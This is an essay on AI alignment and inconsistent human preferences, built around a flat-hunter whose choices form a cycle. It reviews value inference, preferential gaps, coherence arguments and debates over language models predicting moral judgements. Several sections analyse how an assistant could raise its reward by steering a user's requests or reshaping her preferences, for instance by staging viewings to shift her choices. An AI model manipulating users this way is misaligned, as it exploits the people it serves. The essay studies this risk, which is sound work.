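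The commenter replied that there does seem to be a fact about what someone wants overall, even if it is hard to predict. Without one, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem. Steiner wasn't convinced that there is such a fact, because more than one combination of a goal and an error model fits human behaviour. The commenter pointed out that this shows only that outsiders can't infer a person's values from behaviour, not that the values don't exist, and suggested that evolution and brain data might provide the missing evidence. Steiner answered that evolution helps only if one already knows what evolved creatures tend to want.

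The commenter is right that Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is about inference and can't prove that people have no overall goal. But even if people have no overall goal, it doesn't follow that there is no alignment problem. If nothing settles whether A, B or C is best for the flat-hunter, an AI system that pays a rent of 1,000 for flat A when the landlord is asking 900 has still served her badly. Russell makes a related point in the passage that Gardels quotes. He thinks machines could resolve most moral dilemmas the wrong way without catastrophe, and that the survival of the human race isn't a dilemma. There can be clear answers about the worst outcomes without a complete ranking of the others. However, if nothing settles which flat is best for her, a claim to have found the best one must be false.

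A different argument in the same thread is that a good predictor will represent people's values whether or not those values are coherent, because people use their stated values to model themselves, and those models affect what they do. One commenter compares this to predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. A critic accepts that a superintelligent system would understand all this, but doubts that what people say they want, or would endorse after enlightened reflection, would extend coherently to circumstances far outside human experience. If it doesn't, a predictor could represent someone's values accurately even though those values don't determine what the person would want in such circumstances.

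### Preferences with gaps

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the demand for one complete goal. They use the term "preferentist" for a group of views that alignment researchers often hold together. On these views, people approximately maximise a utility function, and rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise one too. Aligning an AI with one person then means satisfying that person's preferences, and aligning it with many means satisfying their combined preferences.

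In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative model of choice, people first evaluate options by separate standards, then try to weigh those standards against each other, and then decide. The flat-hunter might judge each flat on rent, noise and daylight and find that she has no settled way to combine the results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure country with no political freedom. A person may prefer neither without regarding them as equally good, which they call a preferential gap. A small improvement to one option can distinguish this gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two flats will take whichever becomes slightly cheaper, but someone torn between them may still be torn after the discount.

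The classic objection is that gaps in her preferences let other people exploit her. Suppose she can't rank A against C and holds a discounted lease on A. She swaps it for C, then swaps C for A at full price. Her preferences allow both swaps, but she has lost the discount for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Thornley, who points out that she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the discounted lease, she would refuse the full-price one.

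The same rule would keep someone who always chose according to the flat-hunter's cycle from trading in circles. Starting from B, she would swap to A but then refuse C, because she prefers B to C and has already given up B. Starting from A, she would stop at C, and starting from C, she would stop at B. The rule protects her money, but the flat she ends up with depends on the one she started with.

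Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposes giving AI systems explicitly uncertain objectives. He starts from the ethics of population size, where several plausible principles together imply a cycle of populations, each better than the next. He suggests treating some comparisons between these populations as undecided, and proves that at least two must be undecided.

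The flats show why leaving one comparison undecided isn't enough. If a system keeps A over B and B over C, transitivity implies A over C, so it can't leave that comparison undecided. It could keep only A over B, which would exclude flat B without choosing between A and C. But it could equally keep only B over C, which would exclude C, or only C over A, which would exclude A. Her even cycle gives no reason to prefer one of these options to the others, so a system that treats her three preferences alike has to leave all three comparisons undecided.

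Eckersley also considers systems that give probabilities to different rankings, so that a system might be 70% sure that A is better than B. A system couldn't take these probabilities directly from the flat-hunter's choices, because no mixture of rankings fits those choices.

A system with gaps still needs a way to respond when it reaches one. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random or look harder for an option that is clearly better, among other strategies. He doesn't think any of them is ideal. If the system does nothing, for instance, someone else may rent the flat.

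Asking for supervision works badly if the system misunderstands the answer. Most preference data come from annotators who must pick one of two outputs. Benavoli and colleagues show that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may choose at random and then choose differently when she sees the same pair again. In an assistance game, looking irrational reduces her control, since the assistant has less reason to consult someone it models as unreliable.

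The person who tosses a coin on half of all questions might be torn on those and judge the other half perfectly. Her answers would agree with each other 75% of the time, so an assistant that assumes one error rate for every question would conclude that she misjudges about 15% of the time. In the lease example, it would then sign without asking whenever it was more than 85% confident, even for leases she would judge perfectly, where asking her would be better.

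Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants must be able to represent incomplete preferences. Letting annotators say that they can't choose would be a sensible start. Eckersley notes that some systems already let people express uncertainty or indifference, but they treat the answer either as no information or as a sign that the options are about equally good. Neither interpretation is right for someone who is torn between the options.

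Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models should themselves be "reasonably" inconsistent in their moral judgements. They distinguish six meanings of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency can be justified and desirable under each. Models would normally be consistent, but could depart from this for recognisable moral or contextual reasons if they made those reasons transparent. Stenseke and colleagues criticise recent benchmarks for treating consistency as good without qualification.

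Their condition separates differences in judgment that a model can justify from those it can't. For example, a model can give a good reason for helping to keep a surprise party secret while refusing to help hide a debt from a spouse, but not for changing its verdict when someone swaps the order of two sentences. Because language models can produce plausible reasons for almost any verdict, a benchmark would need to check whether the stated reason affects the model's answers.

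### How alignment papers define values

The views that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise are common in at least one part of the literature. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. They started with four influential papers, found 576 later ones that cited them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Two of the researchers annotated each paper.

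| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

The kappa values are low partly because most papers got the same answer on some questions, which makes chance agreement high. Smart and colleagues say that agreement averaged about 85%, but the figures they list for 15 questions average only 70%. The findings about preferences and utility maximisation are the most reliable of the four, and the one about unchanging values provides very little information.

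The choice of starting papers also affects the results. All four are about training models with human preferences or feedback, so the papers that cite them were likely to use the same methods. Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximisation isn't surprising, because utility maximisation is built into reinforcement learning from human feedback. The review is therefore better evidence about research on that method than about alignment research in general.

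Leaving values undefined is sometimes reasonable. One paper in the sample says explicitly that it doesn't need to solve hard questions about human values, because it aims only to prevent catastrophic outcomes. The omission matters more when a developer claims to have aligned a system with human values. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because of such a claim, which nobody had independently evaluated.

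### When a system can change the people it predicts

If an AI system's goal is to satisfy predicted preferences, it can do better by serving people well or by making them easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show how an ordinary objective can create this incentive. Suppose an assistant receives a reward R(s, c), where s is the state of the world and c is the task the user has set, and that it maximises the total over time:

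U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

The designer intends the user to choose the tasks, but the assistant's total depends on her choices. If finding a flat usually earns 0.6 and making a playlist usually earns 0.9, the assistant gains 0.3 each time it persuades her to ask for a playlist instead.

As a remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest leaving gaps in the assistant's preferences. The assistant would compare two histories of the world only if the user set the same tasks at the same times in both. It would still try to do each task well, but would have no preference about which tasks she set, and so no reason to influence her choice. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

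A system can also gain by changing what people want. Suppose a letting system earns 1 point whenever the flat-hunter picks the flat it recommends. She picks A over B 70% of the time, so the system does best by recommending A, which earns it an average of 0.7. If it shows her A on sunny days and B in the rain, and she starts picking A 95% of the time, its average rises to 0.95. An accurate predictive model makes this easier, because the system can use it to find the presentation that will influence her most.

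Even a system trained only to make accurate forecasts has this incentive if its outputs can reach her. While her percentages stay the same, no forecast of her choices can have an expected log loss below 0.881 bits. If the system gets her to pick A over B 95% of the time, the lowest possible expected loss for that pair falls to 0.286 bits. This can't happen when researchers score a model on choices people have already made, because its forecasts can't affect those choices.

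Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably influence preferences, so alignment has to govern that influence. They cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. People who waver may therefore be both the hardest to fit to one coherent goal and the easiest to change. Kanwal and Tran add that even asking people about their preferences can affect those preferences.

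One proposal is to judge AI systems by how people's preferences develop over time. Preferences should remain coherent, rest on good information and be ones that people endorse on reflection, and there should be limits on manipulation. Coherence alone would be a dangerous target, because a system could achieve it by convincing the flat-hunter that daylight doesn't matter, which would break her cycle of preferences and put flat A first. She might object to this beforehand but be grateful for it afterwards, so whether she endorses the change depends on when someone asks her.

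Forbidding all influence would be too strict. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health programmes deliberately shape preferences, and a letting agent who mentions a noisy road also influences the client. One option is to ask the flat-hunter in advance what kinds of influence she would accept. She might want to hear about noise levels but not want the system to choose the weather for each viewing. Her answer could also change, but the system could follow it without having to rank the flats for her.

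## Checking an argument that starts from human inconsistency

Many arguments about alignment start from the fact that people are inconsistent and end with a claim about what AI systems can learn or should do. A reader can check such an argument in three steps.

1. Find every word like "consistent", "coherent" or "stable" in the premises. Write down what it describes (one person's choices, a model's probabilities, a group's opinions) and what property it means there.
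2. Write down what the conclusion requires. It might be accurate predictions, a ranking of outcomes, a way to separate goals from mistakes, or an AI system that acts on the result.
3. Try the flat-hunter, whose choices are predictable but fit no ranking. If the premises are true of her and the conclusion is false, the argument needs another premise. Work out what that premise would be and whether anyone has defended it.

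People who choose in circles can still be predictable. The flat-hunter chooses in circles, and three percentages, one for each pair of flats, predict her choices as well as anything can. The argument that no model can predict such people assumes that a model must rank the options to predict choices between them. This is false, because pairwise models predict those choices without a ranking.

A counterexample shows only that the premises don't guarantee the conclusion, which may still be true or likely. If the conclusion is about what many people want, one flat-hunter isn't enough to test it.

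### "People have no stable values, so an AI can't learn them"

Some critics argue that value learning assumes a finite, stable set of facts about a person that predicts her choices and is also morally good. If there is no such set, they say, learning will be impossible or useless, or will never settle on an answer.

Much of the critics' evidence is about how strongly behaviour depends on the situation. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 10% of those in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. The critics also cite an estimate that someone's traits or past behaviour have a correlation of at most 0.3 with what they do in a new situation, which would account for at most 9% of the variation.

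"Stable" here means behaving the same way in different situations. A predictive model needs only that people respond to the same situation with roughly the same probabilities each time. Suppose half the students are in a hurry. A forecaster who doesn't know which ones can't get below a log loss of about 0.95 bits per student, but one who does know can reach 0.71. So the experiment counts against predicting people from their character alone, but it also shows that a better model should include their situation, such as whether they are in a hurry.

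The flat-hunter has no stable ranking, but a researcher can still learn her percentages by counting her choices. The estimates would not converge if those percentages changed faster than the researcher could collect data.

The argument works if we add the premise that value learning has to recover one fixed goal. Ambitious value learning aims to do that, so the argument is a serious objection to it. One reply is that an AI system could learn a lot without a complete set of values, because at almost any moment nearly everyone would rather not be injured or lose someone they love. The critics answer that a full and safe list of such preferences would be hard to make. That worry is reasonable, but a list can be incomplete even if every preference on it is stable.

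The critics themselves partly separate prediction from finding a goal. They want researchers to consider alternatives, including full models of a person's brain, which could predict behaviour without identifying any values. They also think stable values could be dangerous, a concern that doesn't depend on inconsistency. For example, a taste for rich food does limited harm partly because people get full, but a system that maximised it would have no such limit.

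*The Specification Trap* (2025) also claims that the main research programme in alignment addresses a problem that "cannot be solved as stated". Its argument combines three philosophical problems, including that descriptive data can't settle what ought to happen and that human values are irreducibly plural. The point about data agrees with Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, but by itself it rules out only inferring a goal from data alone. A developer can still add normative assumptions openly, but then has to defend them.

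### "A utility function fits everything people do, so they have one"

This inference came up in a forum dispute about the Allais paradox, in which many people make a pair of choices that violates expected utility theory. In a standard version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many take the chance of $5 million.

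No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. Taking the certain million implies that

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0),

and taking the 10% chance of $5 million implies the opposite.

One participant in the dispute replied that some utility function always fits. If necessary, it can include a strong preference for sneezing at a particular second on a particular day. A critic called this the "Texas Sharpshooter" utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. (It is the trivial function that also makes a rock a utility maximiser.)

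The phrase "has a utility function" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion. In the premise, it means only that some function gives the highest number to whatever the person did. In the conclusion, it means that the person ranks outcomes in a way that could guide someone who wants to help her. The flat-hunter has a utility function only in the first sense.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Their utilities apply to lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes, so the critic also argued that a function with only the values 0 and 1 can't be a utility function in their sense. This objection seems weak, because the defender can give each lottery its expected value, which can lie between 0 and 1. The critic's stronger objection was that the theorem can't show that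 people have utility functions, because it assumes that they can rank all the options.

The defender suggested giving simpler utility functions more weight. Functions about sneezing should then count for little, because people mostly act for understandable purposes. Mindermann and Armstrong's result suggests that this won't work, because a reward for "whatever she does" is part of one of the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour.

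The defender also suggested that, although a model without a utility function might predict people better, anyone who wants to help a person get what she wants has to model her as having one. The argument depends on this premise about help. The critic rejected it, saying that people want many things, some of which conflict, and that a helper should model them that way.

If the flat-hunter wants low rent, quiet and daylight and has no settled way to weigh them, the critic's description fits her better. The defender is right that someone who rents a flat for her has to trade these off. But that requires one decision about one flat, which is much less than a utility function for everything she might ever want.

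### "Language models predict moral judgements, so the target has been found"

In 2023, a long debate began about what GPT-4's answers to moral questions implied for alignment. It concerned earlier claims by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Their challenger said they had treated two problems as hard: specifying a function that measures how good any outcome is, and making an AI system care about that function.

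The challenger argued that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an ordinary person, and would output its judgement when asked. Developers could soon use a model like this as the function, so specifying the function was easier than MIRI had expected. The challenger explicitly did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy.

MIRI researchers replied that they had always expected advanced AI to be good at predicting human judgements. They thought the hard part was getting the right goal into a system's preferences, and that complex human values make this harder because there is more to get right. One of them said that a machine could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody thinks telephones solve part of the alignment problem.

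The two sides also seemed to mean different things by "human values". A person's values could be whatever she says when asked, which GPT-4 can often predict. Or they could be what she would conclude after much longer and better reflection. To predict those conclusions, a model would have to anticipate new ideas and arguments, and small errors in how it represents human reflection could lead to very different results.

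The flat-hunter shows a problem even with the simpler meaning. Even if a model predicts her judgements perfectly, its most likely answers about which of two flats she would call better will form the same cycle as her choices, so they can't supply a value for each flat. The model could instead predict her score out of ten for each flat. Those scores would produce a ranking but, as with preference reversals, it might not match her choices, so a developer would still have to decide which way of asking to trust. The way of asking will rarely matter for a question like whether to rescue someone from a fire.

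Predicting judgements accurately is also less useful if a system searches for whatever scores best. Suppose a system considers a million plans, five of which are excellent. It uses a judge that correctly identifies all five but also rates one in every 100,000 of the others as excellent. The judge is almost always right, but about 15 plans will get the top rating and only five will deserve it. If the system picks one of these at random, it will choose wrongly about two times in three.

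The claim that the target has been found therefore assumes that ordinary human judgement, as captured by a model, is a good enough standard even under this kind of pressure. The challenger partly defended this assumption, saying that it would be unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement and that MIRI's own writing had asked for much less than perfect goals. Large numbers of AI systems with human-level abilities and good values could also help with the remaining problems. But the challenger accepted that pushing a human-level specification to extremes might produce strange errors, and that people would still need ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The evidence supports the conclusion that specifying human values is easier than many people feared, but not that the problem is solved.

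A similar exchange followed in 2025, after someone claimed that researchers had basically solved the problem of getting a general AI system to internalise human values before it becomes superintelligent. A critic pointed to jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training, and argued that a model hasn't internalised values if a piece of text can make it act against them. The first person replied that "solved" was probably an overstatement and that "generalise" would have been a better word than "internalise". They meant that researchers now have a plausible descriptive model of human values, where previously they had none. This revised claim is about prediction and is much easier to defend.

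Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports more recent versions of the disagreement. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, says that models trained on human text understand human values "fairly innately now". But his optimism also depends on developers being able to fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says that researchers are still working in "easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Predicting human judgements won't solve the problem he has in mind, since people may not be able to judge what a superhuman system is doing.

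### "People have no coherent goal, so alignment is meaningless"

In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding argues that nobody can solve the alignment problem with any precision, even in principle. Neither of his two reasons is about people who make circular choices.

One reason is that people disagree. Some think the future should ideally contain no sentient beings, while others think it should contain an enormous number. No single goal can satisfy both groups, but each group's view may be coherent.

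His other reason is that a person's present preferences don't cover most future situations. He compares this to asking what our ancestors ten million years ago would have wanted us to do about colonising space. Someone who has never considered a question may have no preference about it, even if her existing preferences are consistent.

These problems differ from a cycle, as the example of the flats can show. Suppose one person ranks the flats A, B, C but has no view about a houseboat that someone might build next year. Or suppose two tenants have to share a flat, and one ranks the flats A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A.

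| Case | Can each person compare every pair? | Does each person's view fit a ranking? | Do the people involved agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flat-hunter | Yes | No | Only one person is involved |
| The person with no view about the houseboat | No | Yes, for the flats | Only one person is involved |
| The two tenants | Yes | Yes | No |

An AI system can't handle all three cases the same way. It could wait until the houseboat exists and then ask, but waiting won't help two tenants who already know what they want. They need a fair compromise, such as flat B or a lower share of the rent for whoever gives way. For groups, some alignment researchers suggest limiting AI systems to changes that leave nobody worse off, or that everyone affected understands and accepts. This seems sensible for two tenants, but for millions of people it would rule out nearly everything, because almost any action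 has side effects on somebody.

Vinding supports his claim about gaps by arguing that a brain can't hold a precise description of the whole world, so it can't hold precise preferences about every state the world might be in. This doesn't quite follow, because a short rule can rank a huge number of outcomes. Someone who always prefers to pay less for the same flat has ranked every possible rent, including rents she has never thought about. De Font-Reaulx's example of the scorpion in the bedroom also shows that people's basic values often extend to new cases. So Vinding also needs the premise that no such rules settle the important cases.

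He has some evidence for that premise. Small amounts of new information can reverse someone's view of a moral question, and he says a modest number of new arguments changed his own mind about a central question in ethics. If a person's answer depends on which arguments she happens to hear, her present preferences may not determine an answer.

Even so, alignment would be meaningless only if it meant doing exactly what people want in every situation. Vinding calls precise control of the future a "pipe dream" but thinks it still makes sense to work on safety and to give machines rules that reflect people's rough values and compromises between them. Those who deny that there is any fact about what a person wants overall come closer to concluding that alignment is meaningless, but clear answers about the worst outcomes may be enough to make it meaningful.

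Another defence of the stronger conclusion is that an aligned system arguably shouldn't disobey or work against the person it serves, but may have to if her preferences are inconsistent. If the flat-hunter asks for A in the morning and C in the evening, the system can't carry out both requests. It could imitate her, cycle included, but imitation isn't always helpful, since a person who wants coffee doesn't want a robot that drinks coffee. Full obedience is therefore sometimes impossible, and the system needs a rule for such cases, such as acting on her latest request or asking her before signing anything. But it doesn't follow that every possible action would serve her equally well.

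### "Capable AI will be coherent, so people must supply a coherent goal"

According to coherence arguments, agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources. The standard example is a money pump, like the dealer's trades with the stamp-collector. Other kinds of inconsistency can waste resources in similar ways. The proposed remedy is to give outcomes consistent numerical values and maximise their expected value. Many people have concluded that advanced AI systems will tend to do this, which would make them dangerous if their goals differ from ours.

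In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes an objection by Rohin Shah. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't necessarily fallen for a money pump, because she may have wanted the trip. Rationality doesn't limit what an agent can want, so a creature that only twitches on the ground might want that series of twitches. If any behaviour can maximise some utility function, we can't predict what an AI system will do just from knowing that it maximises one. In particular, we can't infer that it will gather resources or pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

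Grace has two answers. One is that coherence matters for what it makes likely, while Shah's objection is about what it logically guarantees. The twitching creature shows that a coherent agent could behave harmlessly, but most agents that become more coherent won't end up like that.

She also answers that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes that the upgrade was for. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence. But if the assistant really cares about the user's money and access to the gym, and weighs them differently at each step, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

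This answer depends on preferences being something inside an agent, separate from its behaviour. To make that plausible, Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably move once the couple agrees.

She doesn't claim that advanced AI is certain to become goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument may also not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it.

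Even if Grace is right, the conclusion about people doesn't follow, because "coherent" describes the AI system in the premise and human preferences in the conclusion. A forecaster that tries to minimise its log loss has one coherent goal, and it can predict the flat-hunter perfectly even though her choices fit no goal. An AI letting agent could also have the single goal of giving her accurate information and signing only what she approves, and neither system needs her to rank the flats.

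The argument needs a further premise, that the AI system's utility function must be the person's own. The preferentist views that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise include something close to this premise, and an example from Grace gives it some support. Suppose a man refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and his AI system then buys him one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system may be coherent by its own standards, but together they have wasted $2. So people have a reason to want AI systems whose preferences match theirs. But that doesn't show that people's preferences are coherent, and a system could also remove the mismatch by changing what the person wants.

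The pressure that Grace describes could also affect the flat-hunter if developers train an AI system on her choices and it ends up with preferences that form the same cycle. Grace guesses that agents which become more coherent will usually stay close to where they started. But the three repairs of this cycle are equally close to the original, and each puts a different flat first. Grace says that the right way for an agent to correct its own incoherence may not be well defined, and that what it does will depend on its design. The system might therefore choose a favourite flat for her because of how its developers built it, even though nothing in her choices favoured that flat over the other two.
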